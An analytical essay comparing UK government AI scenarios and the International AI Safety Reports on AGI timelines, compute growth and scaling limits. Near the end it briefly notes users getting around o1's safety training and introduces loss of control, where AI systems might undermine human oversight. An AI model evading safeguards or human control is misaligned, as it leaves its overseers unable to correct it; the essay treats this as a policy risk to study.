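The full report is dated January 2024 on its cover, but the government published it on 28 April 2025. Each scenario includes "key turning points in 2025", and about a third of that year had passed by publication.

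In AI Disappoints, an "AI bust" in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis and investors pull out. In reality, investment was growing, and the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The Wild West scenario, in which authoritarian states begin to market capable and cheap AI products around the world in 2025, was closer to events. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs.

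A scenario can still be useful after part of its story proves wrong, because officials test policies against its end state. But anyone using the "AI Disappoints" scenario in mid-2025 needed a new reason for progress to stall.

### The 2026 revision

GO-Science published five new scenarios on 15 June 2026, working with the AI Security Institute and DSIT. It kept the method and made job losses a sixth critical uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. The five scenarios share three capability trajectories.

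| Trajectory to 2030 | Scenarios, with the closest from 2023 | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn (AI Disappoints); Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | Writes nearly all code and does software tasks that take a person days; weak at open-ended work and original ideas |
| Progress continues | Augmented Growth (new); Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | Matches an average human at most cognitive tasks and can work alone on tasks that take a person a month or longer |
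| Progress takes off | Take-Off (Knife Edge, with parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI) | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and automates AI research, which speeds up progress further |

The whole range of AI capability in the scenarios rose between 2023 and 2026. In the slowest 2023 scenario, AI in 2030 struggled with multi-step tasks, while in the slowest 2026 scenario it outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity. The average capability score still fell from 3.6 to 2.6, because GO-Science scores capability relative to the present, and even a 1 now stands for systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026. The lower scores therefore don't mean that GO-Science has become more cautious.

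AGI has also moved from the edge of the range of scenarios to the middle. The glossary keeps the 2023 definition, which AI that matches an average human at most cognitive tasks seems to meet. On that reading, AGI exists by 2030 in three of the five scenarios, including both of those in which progress merely continues. Elsewhere in the document, GO-Science cited a stricter definition, under which AGI can do any cognitive task that a human can, and only the Take-Off scenario comes close to meeting it.

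GO-Science repeated its 2023 advice that policymakers not "over-fixate" on AGI, but readers who don't check the glossary may miss how much the outlook has changed.

#### How fast is "continues"?

The trend in 50% time horizons is a rough check on the trajectories. GO-Science cited figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the horizon for software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, one roughly every three months. In an annex, however, GO-Science gave the doubling time as about seven months, citing research from 2025.

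Going from 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 3.7 more doublings:

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Early 2027 |
| 7 months | Spring 2028 |

Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach month-long software tasks about two years before 2030. The slow trajectory looks even more cautious, because its AI in 2030 is doing tasks that take a person days, although progress slows only after 2028. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would already be nearly three working weeks by the start of 2028.

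GO-Science warned against this kind of reading, partly because time-horizon tests have known limits and partly because the trajectories also reflect expert judgement and other evidence. I still expect the software part of the range to prove too low before the rest does, because the measured trend is strongest there.

#### The reasons GO-Science gave

An annex compares the old scenarios with the new. GO-Science replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn because AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", and developers could find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed. It lowered Open Frontier's capability score from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown. It added Augmented Growth, an economic boom in which most people keep their jobs, to balance the risks with opportunities.

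GO-Science kept the rule against new UK policy, but the Augmented Growth scenario seems to conflict with it. In that scenario, the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, have agreed shared safety standards for the most capable systems. They could hardly have agreed these without the UK government.

GO-Science treated runaway self-improvement as a wildcard in 2023, but in Take-Off, automated AI research sets off "rapid recursive improvements", and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually everything. The annex doesn't explain this change, the biggest at the top of the range. Its entry for Take-Off covers the scenario's safety and cooperation scores and the merging of two old scenarios. The closest GO-Science came to giving a reason was in the introduction, where it described models that reason before answering, agents that complete longer tasks, and the growth in investment.

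GO-Science explained what the date of AGI might depend on. AGI could come well after 2030 if the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, has fundamental limits and developers need a new approach. It could come before 2030 if giving models more time to compute before answering keeps improving their results, or if skills learned in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, carry over to work that is harder to check. These conditions are more specific than the two broad views in the October 2023 paper, and researchers can test them.

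GO-Science put the likelihood of each scenario outside the report's scope, arguing that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. I don't find this convincing. A department can't prepare equally for every future, so it has to give some more weight, and it will do this better with rough probabilities than with none. GO-Science's labels also favour one trajectory. They describe one as a slowdown from current trends, another as a continuation and the last as a sudden acceleration, so most people will treat the continuation as the default. AI that matches an average human at most cognitive tasks by 2030 is therefore the nearest thing to a headline date in GO-Science's work, although GO-Science never presented it as a forecast.

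### How departments have used the scenarios

GO-Science recommended three exercises. In *stress-testing*, officials ask whether a policy would still work in each scenario. In *backcasting*, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the third, they ask how a sudden shock would affect their plans. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), from the trade publication Global Government Forum, listed six prompts for departments from the revised report, such as what they would need to measure to know which future was approaching.

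The result of a stress test depends heavily on the scenarios chosen. For example, a department's plan to train thousands of junior programmers would look sensible in AI Disappoints, where most jobs are unaffected, but poor in every scenario of the 2026 set, because AI writes nearly all code even in the slowest one.

According to GO-Science, departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and the scenarios are in regular demand. Staff from twelve departments, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the revision. GO-Science is describing its own product here, and its one detailed case study includes no example of a policy that changed as a result.

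The case study comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the revised scenarios and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The department assumed high AI capability, so it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It reasoned that the strategic question for health and care is how the UK deploys and governs advanced AI, rather than whether such AI will exist.

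That may well be the right assumption, but it leaves out the two scenarios in which progress slows. If the NHS came to rely on AI to fill staff shortages, the plan would be most likely to fail in those scenarios. GO-Science had left the pace of progress open, but the first department in its published example chose one before starting the test.

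## The interim international report of May 2024

The interim report, by Bengio's team, came out nearly seven months after GO-Science published some dates for AGI. Section 2.4 covers how fast capabilities would improve in the coming years, but gives no date for AGI. It says instead that experts disagreed about the pace, and explains what they disagreed about.

### Who had the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024) sets out the rules for writing the report. The chair had the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Panel members were to meet at least twice and comment on drafts, and a secretariat collected their comments and coordinated the edits.

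The contributor list has 75 people besides the chair: 16 writers, a scientific lead, 26 senior advisers and 32 panel members. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated one panel member. Some were academics and others were officials, such as Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, and Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Panel members could criticise what the report said about the pace of AI, but they couldn't insist on changes.

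The UK government's publicity made the panel's role sound larger than it was. The press release for the launch, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, described the report as research "supported by over 30 nations", and the publication page says that the panel oversaw the work. Under the rules the panel only advised, and according to the report's disclaimer it doesn't represent the views of any government that supported it. Its passages on timelines therefore can't fairly be quoted as something that 30 governments had agreed.

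In a note at the end, Bengio explained that he had excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, although countries chose their own nominees and Japan's was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group. The writers also cited plenty of research by AI companies, which they marked with asterisks in the reference list. But they had no equivalent of the laboratory staff who told GO-Science that AGI was possible within 5 to 10 years. Leaving those people out reduced the commercial bias that had worried GO-Science, but also meant losing their inside knowledge. Bengio invited companies to submit evidence for the full report.

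Under the rules, if the panel couldn't reach consensus, the chair decided, and members who still disagreed with the near-final version could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Writers and senior advisers didn't have this option, so any disagreement among them about the pace of progress went unrecorded.

Only one panel member used the option. Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee, objected that the report's tone was too negative. He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for more on how generative AI affects society, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. According to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe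 described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, so others may have shared his complaint.

No panel member recorded an objection to the report's treatment of timelines. This is only weak evidence that they agreed with it, because the wording was vague enough to fit almost any view.

### Slow, rapid or extremely rapid

According to the central sentence of section 2.4, experts "variously support the possibility" of capabilities advancing slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The government repeated this sentence among the key takeaways on its publication page. The writers probably could not have avoided a sentence like this, because the rules required them to say where and why experts disagreed and to present the debate objectively.

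Bengio's team gave no numbers for the three speeds. They didn't say what AI would be able to do after five years of slow or rapid progress, or count how many experts held each view. "Support the possibility" is also a very weak phrase. An expert who puts the chance of slow progress at 70%, rapid progress at 20% and extremely rapid progress at 10% supports the possibility of all three, so the report's sentence would be true even if every expert held that same view.

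The highlights of the executive summary are a little more informative. They report that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". But even these two groups can overlap, because someone who thinks a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome can still think extremely rapid progress is possible.

The report comes closest to defining "extremely rapid" advances 25 pages later, in a section on jobs. It says there that such advances could include AI that matches or surpasses human experts in almost any cognitive task, which is close to its own definition of AGI. An official who read only section 2.4 could easily miss that "extremely rapid" might mean AGI.

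The interim report also states, correctly and usefully for policymakers, that no agreed method exists for predicting the pace of progress. This doesn't explain the missing numbers, because a summary can report the results of several disputed methods. The section on jobs does so for economic forecasts. Many economists expected modest effects on the wider economy over the next decade, while some expected substantial effects within five to ten years. Ministers can use those estimates. The prediction that AI progress could be "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" excludes only a complete halt.

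### Would more of the same be enough?

According to the interim report, the main dispute behind the three speeds was whether scaling and refining existing techniques would keep producing rapid progress, or whether large advances would need new research breakthroughs. GO-Science had found the same two camps in its interviews, and the interim report added each camp's arguments.

The case for scaling starts with past progress. In 2019 the best language model couldn't reliably write a coherent paragraph, and by 2024 the leading models were approaching human scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning. Some researchers think these gains reflect real improvements in understanding. They expect that much more compute, perhaps with "moderate conceptual innovations", could lead to AI that performs at or above a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. The only reference for this view is a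 2023 paper with Bengio as first author and Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead, as last author. Citing it was proper, but it doesn't show how widely other researchers shared the view.

Sceptics reply that *deep learning*, the use of large neural networks on which all these systems depend, lacks some components of intelligence, and that scaling won't supply them. The writers listed four:

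- causal reasoning, which means working out what an action would change rather than only which things tend to occur together
- abstraction, or getting a general rule from a few examples
- common sense
- a flexible *world model*, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict what will happen in unfamiliar situations

Some of the failures described in the report fit this diagnosis. For example, a model that has learned from the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" can't automatically answer "Who was the ninth Chancellor of Germany?" Transformers also have fundamental limits, in principle, on combining steps of reasoning, though according to the report it is unclear how much these limits matter in practice.

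Two of the sceptical references, an address by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and a book on causation by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, date from 2018 and 2019, before GPT-3. Both make arguments about deep learning in general and couldn't account for the later abilities of larger language models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's 2023 comparison of humans and GPT-4 on abstract puzzles is much better evidence because it tested one of the most capable models of the time.

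The interim report says that if the sceptics are right, human-level AI could take many years, because major breakthroughs are rare and unpredictable. The transformer dates from 2017 and was still the most significant innovation seven years later. Developers have also built their infrastructure and habits around existing methods, which could slow the adoption of a better one. Rarity is a fair reason to expect a delay, but unpredictability isn't, because a breakthrough might also come next year.

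The interim report then tried to reconcile the two sides. It said that current systems reason less well than most humans, but that each generation improves on the last, and that many researchers are trying to adapt the models for *system 2* reasoning (slow, deliberate reasoning) and for acting on their own. Both sides could accept this description of the present, but they disagree about whether the improvement will continue to human level.

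A deeper problem is that the two positions differ partly in degree. One side allows for moderate innovations and the other says significant ones are needed, but nobody has said how to tell a moderate innovation from a significant one. If AGI arrived after researchers found a new way to train models to reason, both sides could claim to have been right.

### From 4x a year to the end of 2026

The report's firmest numbers are about inputs. Bengio's team estimated that, for the leading models, training compute was growing 4x a year, training data 2.5x and algorithmic efficiency between 1.5x and 3x. Much of the evidence came from the research group Epoch AI. Tamay Besiroglu, who was on its staff, was in the report's writing group.

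These figures are rough. For data, the body of the report also gives growth of 10x every three years, or about 2.2x a year, and a rise from two billion *tokens* (words or parts of words) in 2017 to over three trillion in 2023, or about 3.4x a year. The range for algorithmic efficiency is wide partly because it combines different fields. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or 1.7x a year. In language modelling, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. The top of the range was therefore more relevant to forecasts of language models.

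The interim report makes only one dated projection. If these trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would be training some models with 40x to 100x the compute of the largest existing ones, using methods 3x to 20x more efficient. The executive summary compares these future models with those published in 2023, and section 2.4 with those "currently published", so the projection could cover 3 years or about 2.6 years. The table compounds the yearly rates over both periods.

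| Input | Growth per year | After 2.6 years | After 3 years | Projection for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x | 37x | 64x | 40x to 100x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 3x | 2.9x to 17x | 3.4x to 27x | 3x to 20x |

The projection is thus roughly what simple compounding gives. The 100x end needs slightly faster growth, about 4.6x a year for three years.

The projection depends more on its starting point than on its growth rate. A section on energy use put the largest training runs of 2023 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would make the projection 2 to 5 × 10²⁷. But the largest run with a publicly reported figure, for a model called Inflection-2, used 10²⁵, and starting from that figure makes the projected models one-fifth as large. Anyone checking the projection has to choose between these two starting points.

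If gains in compute and efficiency multiply, the low ends of the two ranges combine to 120x and the high ends to 2,000x. If a capability needs 1,000x, as in the earlier worked example, it would arrive before the end of 2026 at the high end and a little over a year later at the low end, so the seventeenfold uncertainty about inputs moves the date surprisingly little.

The 1,000x figure is hypothetical, and without a real figure for the compute that a capability needs, an increase in compute can't be converted into a date. Narrow abilities are also hard to predict. The interim report gives the example of adding large numbers. When asked to work step by step, language models became able to do this accurately only above a certain size. Some researchers think such jumps are partly an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, and that a test giving partial credit would show steadier improvement, but a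 forecaster would still have to choose the right test in advance.

Performance can also improve a great deal without more training compute. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems, GPT-4 at first got 42.5% right. Researchers later reached 84.3% by having it write and run code to check its answers. According to the report, many such improvements, which developers apply after the main training, raised scores on a given benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. They are cheap, so people without large budgets can find them too. The efficiency projection covers training methods and apparently leaves these improvements out, so it may understate how capable the models of 2026 would be.

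### What could stop the scaling

Bengio's team wrote that experts were debating whether developers could keep increasing resources so quickly, and for how long. The team didn't say when each bottleneck might begin to matter, but readers can make rough estimates from its figures.

The large technology companies appeared to have enough cash to make training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. If training runs grew 4x a year, the cash would last between 3.3 and 5 years, until some time between autumn 2027 and spring 2029. After that, funding would be harder to find, though investors might still provide it if the bigger models turned out to be profitable.

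On energy, the interim report cited a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply that a computing provider had recently bought. It could power a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's, around the top of the projection for 2026. Further growth would need more power in one place, since the chips for a training run generally have to be close together, and upgrading an electricity grid takes years of planning and construction. According to the section on environmental risks, if energy use kept growing 3x a year, the largest training run at the end of the decade would consume 90 terawatt-hours, more than half of what all US data centres used in 2022. That growth would almost certainly have to slow before then.

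Chips were the least predictable constraint. A new factory typically takes three to five years to build, so even an immediate response to the 2023 shortages would have come too late for most of the projection period. Memory and packaging were also in short supply. Slower improvement in individual chips mattered less because their efficiency was improving by only about 30% a year, so most of the 4x growth in compute had come from buying more of them.

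High-quality text from the internet could run short by 2030. One remedy is to train on the same text several times. Four passes are roughly equivalent to having four times as much data, although further passes help less. With training data growing 2.5x a year, this would delay the shortage by about 18 months. Training on computer code as well can help as much as doubling the text, which would add another nine months. Synthetic data is another option, though it may not improve models as much as real data.

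None of these figures gives reason to expect recent trends to stop before the end of 2026, though chips are the main doubt. It was therefore reasonable to make the projection conditional on "if recent trends continue", but that assumption is much less reasonable for projections beyond about 2028.

Section 2.4 has much less on what might speed progress up. Its last paragraph mentions that AI was already helping with AI research, and that the effect would become harder to predict as systems improved. AI-assisted research is the most obvious way for progress to become extremely rapid, and DSIT had given it more weight in October 2023. The interim report explains little about why some experts took the fastest of the three speeds seriously.

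### The survey of 2,778 researchers

Section 2.4 cites no survey or forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, although a large survey had been published in January 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey repeated many of the questions from the 2016 and 2022 surveys that GO-Science had used.

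Respondents answered one of two questions about human-level AI. The first was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. The second was when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

| What machines can do | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
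|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task had moved 13 years earlier in one year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The most likely reason is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. A change in who answered is a less likely reason, because Grace and colleagues found that adding four more venues had no notable effect on opinion.

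The forecast dates are much less reliable than the shift towards earlier dates, because they varied with the wording of the question. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of the event, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years for the same event. Even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift doesn't depend on the wording.

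The gap of almost 70 years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations also remained. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain it but suggested some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed. People answering about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

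The interim report first cites the survey in section 4.2.3, on losing control of AI, as one of three references for the statement that "a subset of researchers" now thought sufficiently advanced AI agents could arrive sooner than people had believed. The other two are the 2023 paper by Bengio and others and Bengio's written statement to the US Senate. The section gives none of the survey's figures. "A subset" is an odd description of a survey in which the combined forecast of all respondents had moved by 13 years. The section on jobs doesn't use the survey, although its question about occupations was directly relevant.

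The report cited the survey and had committed to citing only high-quality sources, so poor quality can't be why section 2.4 left out the survey's figures. The reason may have been distrust of expert forecasts. In its section on loss of control, the report said that expert opinion can offer guidance but can't replace research, and Grace and colleagues themselves warned that AI researchers aren't necessarily good at forecasting. But the three speeds are expert opinion too, and the survey would have given readers some idea of how that opinion was spread. Some of the disagreement may also have been milder than the report implied. When the survey asked 671 respondents how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on when machines would do every task, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

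The most useful figure for a minister in May 2024 was probably the 10% date. Researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task within about three years. The wording effects give good reason to doubt that estimate, but governments preparing for the Seoul summit should arguably still have seen it.

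## The first full International AI Safety Report of January 2025

Bengio had eight more months and nearly twice as many writers for the full report, which still gives no date for AGI. The main additions are a compute projection to 2030 and an argument about how governments can make decisions without knowing how fast AI will improve.

### Fourteen companies among the reviewers

Excluding Bengio, who was counted in the January 2025 total of 96 but not in the May 2024 total of 75, the group of experts grew from 75 to 95. Thirteen of the 20 extra people were writers. The new senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, whom GO-Science had also consulted, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Expert Advisory Panel gained one member, Jerry Sheehan of the OECD.

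Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a statement from the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, described all 96 contributors as nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Only the 33 panel members were nominees. The mistake makes it look as if governments' own representatives wrote the passages on the pace of AI. The UK government (2025) said the chair and panel had agreed on the procedures for the report. It kept the secretariat until countries could agree on a permanent home for it.

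Bengio had excluded private-sector input from the interim report, but 14 companies reviewed the full one, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. So did 19 civil society and research organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND. OpenAI isn't listed as a reviewer, although much of the report's evidence on recent progress comes from its models. The acknowledgements name the reviewers but don't include their comments, so readers can't tell whether any company tried to change what the report said about the pace of AI.

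### Three speeds, still without numbers

Section 1.3, on capabilities in the coming years, describes the same three possible speeds of progress as the interim report: slow, rapid and extremely rapid. Bengio's team again put no numbers on them, but this time added that the available evidence and expert opinion supported each of the three. Evidence that equally supports three incompatible outcomes gives no reason to prefer any of them. The section on loss of control has better wording, describing the evidence as "compatible with" all three.

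The report is more useful on the recent past. On MATH, a set of math problems, the best score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2024. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and an early version of OpenAI's o1 scored 70% that September, about the same as people with a PhD in the relevant subject.

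The International AI Safety Report noted that progress on widely used benchmarks had often exceeded experts' expectations. It didn't apply this to its three possible speeds of future progress, although this record is some reason to give the slow one less weight. The counter-argument is that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities. In one study, adding irrelevant sentences to primary school maths problems cut the accuracy of an early version of o1 by 17.5%. At the end of 2024, most experts also agreed that AI couldn't carry out a programming or research project of several days on its own.

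The full report also covers AI speeding up AI research in more detail than the interim report, which gave it a paragraph. In experiments by Wijk and colleagues in 2024, AI agents and human experts worked on the same open-ended problems in AI engineering. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, and the humans did better with eight hours or more. Nobody had studied closely how such help would affect the overall pace of progress, so the case for the fastest speed of progress was still weak.

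### 100x by the end of 2026 and 10,000x by 2030

The International AI Safety Report projected that, if recent trends continued, developers would be training models with about 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026, and about 10,000 times by 2030. The trend was again growth of 4x a year. The report also estimated that the energy used in training was growing 3x a year and hardware efficiency 1.3x a year, which together imply a similar growth rate for compute of 3.9x a year.

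At 4x a year, growth reaches 100x in 3.3 years and 10,000x in 6.6. Those points fall in mid-2026 and late 2029 if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, or in spring 2027 and summer 2030 if counted from the end of 2023. The projections are simple extrapolations, as they were in May 2024.

The baseline is clearer than before, because section 1.3 names GPT-4 as the model to compare with. The figure for GPT-4's training compute is an outside estimate, though, and according to the report such estimates could be wrong by a factor of five, which is equivalent to a little over a year of growth in training compute.

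The projection for algorithmic efficiency changed more. In May 2024 Bengio's team expected methods to become 3x to 20x more efficient by the end of 2026. In January 2025 they expected about 27x, which is 3x a year for three years. The estimate for language modelling was still 2.8x a year, which compounds to about 22x if it isn't rounded up to 3x. Across several fields, the report estimates that efficiency rises tenfold every two to five years, or 1.6x to 3.2x a year, which is almost the same range as in May.

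Multiplying 100x by 27x gives 2,700x, compared with 120x to 2,000x from the interim figures. Officials who read only the executive summary would have missed this, because the summary no longer includes an efficiency figure.

### What might stop it

The interim report left open how long developers could keep scaling. The full report gives a firmer assessment, describing growth at the current rate as "likely feasible" until 2030 and more likely than not to become infeasible after that. This assessment relies largely on one 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, which now had two staff members in the report's writing group. The study's estimates span many orders of magnitude.

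| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, relative to GPT-4 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10,000x, using 1 to 5 gigawatts | Investment and policy decisions |
| Chips | 100,000x | Slow factory construction and component shortages |
| Data | 1,000x to 10 million x | How far images, audio and video can replace text |
| Moving information between chips | 10,000x to 10 million x | New techniques might raise the limit |

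At the low end of the data estimate, developers who increase compute 4x a year would run short of data around the end of 2028. Copyright law might also put some text off limits. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to use in medical research, where checking one result may take months of experiments.

The full report adds a bottleneck that the interim report did not list, the limit on moving information between chips. Training splits the work across many thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and at some size adding more chips no longer helps. The lowest estimate of that size equals the 10,000x scale-up projected for 2030.

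The 5-gigawatt power estimate is hard to reconcile with the interim report of May 2024, which projected that the largest training run at the end of the decade would use 90 terawatt-hours. A 5-gigawatt run would use 44 terawatt-hours over a whole year, and training usually takes weeks or months. Both estimates supposedly extend current growth rates, and section 1.3 doesn't explain why the newer one is so much lower. If the older one is more accurate, power could become a constraint well before 2030.

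The table omits cost because the study covered physical limits, but the report's other figures allow a rough estimate. Training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, and a dollar buys 1.35x as much computing each year, so spending must roughly triple each year for compute to grow 4x. At that rate, a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost about $55 billion. The International AI Safety Report said it was unclear whether the returns would justify such expense. This was probably the most important doubt about the projection, since investors may not pay for scaling until 2030 even if developers could do it.

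### Buying a better answer

*Inference scaling* means letting a trained model use more compute for each answer. The model can write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, or produce many answers and pick the best. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, used chains of thought and scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

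Two studies cited in the report found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used for an answer, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same improvement. If going from 1 cent to 10 cents a question adds ten points to a score, adding another ten points costs $1 a question, and ten more costs $10.

This complicates any timeline estimate that uses training compute. A developer willing to pay a lot per answer can show a capability well before it is cheap enough for ordinary work. The price may then fall quickly. A million words of output at GPT-3's level cost about $25 in 2022 and almost $1 in 2023, when users could switch to a smaller model that performed as well. Forecasters therefore have to say whether their date is for AI doing a task at any price or more cheaply than a person. The survey of 2,778 researchers had used the second definition.

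The International AI Safety Report said inference scaling might overcome some limitations of current systems, and might sustain progress even if larger training runs brought diminishing returns, as one side of the dispute over scaling expected. The report also noted that inference scaling could push total compute above the projected figures, which cover only training.

### The chair's note on o3

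The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out 55 days later, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front. A chart in the note shows how scores had changed since June 2023 on four tests:

- FrontierMath, which has problems in advanced mathematics
- ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles
- AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for elite school students
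- SWE-bench, which uses real software engineering problems

The report gave no dates for future capabilities, but Bengio, its chair, acknowledged that progress had been faster than he expected. He wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests, and had beaten many, but not all, human experts on some of them. He called its abstract reasoning result a breakthrough on a test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought "out of reach".

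He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". One reason was that inference scaling seemed to be working, and DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that researchers could reduce the cost of such scaling. The other was that developers were using AI more in their own work, though nobody yet understood well how this affected the speed of development.

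This evidence was limited because OpenAI had not released o3 and there was no public information about how it handled open-ended work. Some of the newer models in the chart, including o3, had also used more computation per question and additional supporting software, so the chart combines improvements in the models with increases in what developers spent on each answer. Bengio acknowledged the lack of real-world evidence and wrote that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

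Even so, the note is the only part of the report that clearly favours one direction for the pace of progress. Footnotes to several statements about capabilities, including the one about the three speeds, refer readers to it. Bengio wrote it in the first person, but readers could easily take it for a joint finding. Jackson (2025), for example, opened *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, an article for the trade publication TechRepublic, with the o3 breakthrough and attributed the claim to the report.

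The 55 days before publication affected some parts of the report much more than others. The list of top scores was out of date when the report came out, and Bengio warned readers to keep o3 in mind when reading the risk assessments. The compute projections still held, because one new model doesn't change a multi-year trend by much. The statement about three possible speeds of progress also held, but only because no result could contradict it. A long review can't easily be both specific about the latest systems and up to date, and a chair's note can cover one surprise at most.

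### The evidence dilemma

For Bengio, o3 illustrated a problem that his team had named the *evidence dilemma*. The argument goes like this:

1. AI can improve suddenly, and some risks appear with the new capabilities. Cheating with AI in education went from negligible to widespread within a year.
2. Strong evidence about a risk takes time to gather and may not exist until the risk has appeared.
3. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt measures that are ineffective or unnecessary.
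4. A government that waits may be unprepared, or may find that it can no longer reduce the risk.
5. Governments therefore often have to choose which mistake to risk before they know how serious the danger is.

The argument depends on how long a safeguard takes to prepare and how much warning there will be, not on a date for AGI. If a safeguard takes three years to build and clear evidence arrives one year before the harm, waiting for the evidence leaves too little time, whether the harm comes in 2028 or 2048. A report without dates can therefore still inform decisions. An official who thinks AGI is decades away may still have a reason to act now, if the last stage could be fast.

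Companies and governments were trying to avoid the dilemma by preparing a response in advance. Under one approach, a developer commits in advance to adopt specific safeguards if a model shows a named capability. One company had promised layers of protection against misuse if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons, such as biological weapons. Another approach requires developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

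A commitment like this depends on a trigger instead of a date, so it works at any speed of progress, but only if someone notices when a model reaches the trigger. The report gives good reasons to doubt that anyone would. Existing tests often miss hazards, and users found ways around o1's safety training within days of its release.

#### Is it an argument for acting early?

As stated, the dilemma favours neither acting early nor waiting, because it lists a danger on each side. The better choice depends on the costs and probabilities involved. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent half of a £100 billion harm. Building it now is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that the harm will happen and come too quickly for a later response. If the harm would only be £4 billion, that chance has to exceed 50%. The report doesn't give such figures, so a government can't decide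 from the report alone whether to act early.

However, Bengio's team described the two mistakes in a way that favours acting early. In their account, acting too soon wastes effort, while waiting too long may make a solution impossible. But early measures can also do lasting damage, for example by delaying useful medical tools or protecting large companies from smaller competitors. These costs are easy to overlook in a report that leaves the benefits of AI outside its scope. The team did warn that a rule for such a fast-moving market might be out of date by the time it took effect.

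The example of cheating shows that a problem can spread quickly, but it is also weaker than it looks because schools and universities could still respond afterwards. The case for acting on weak evidence requires harms that are both fast and hard to reverse, such as a biological attack.

The dilemma is therefore a good argument for preparations that are cheap and useful whatever happens, such as training government staff to test models, and that also produce some of the missing evidence. It is a much weaker argument for restricting AI development, where a mistake would do far more harm. The team came closer to this balance in the section on loss of control, where they told policymakers to weigh the costs of different kinds of preparation and the possibility that the risk would never materialise.

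### Losing control, and when

*Loss of control* means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts thought this could lead to human extinction, while others considered the scenario implausible. The report split the question of likelihood into whether AI would become capable of undermining human control and, if it did, whether it would use that capability, either because somebody instructed it to or because its training had gone wrong.

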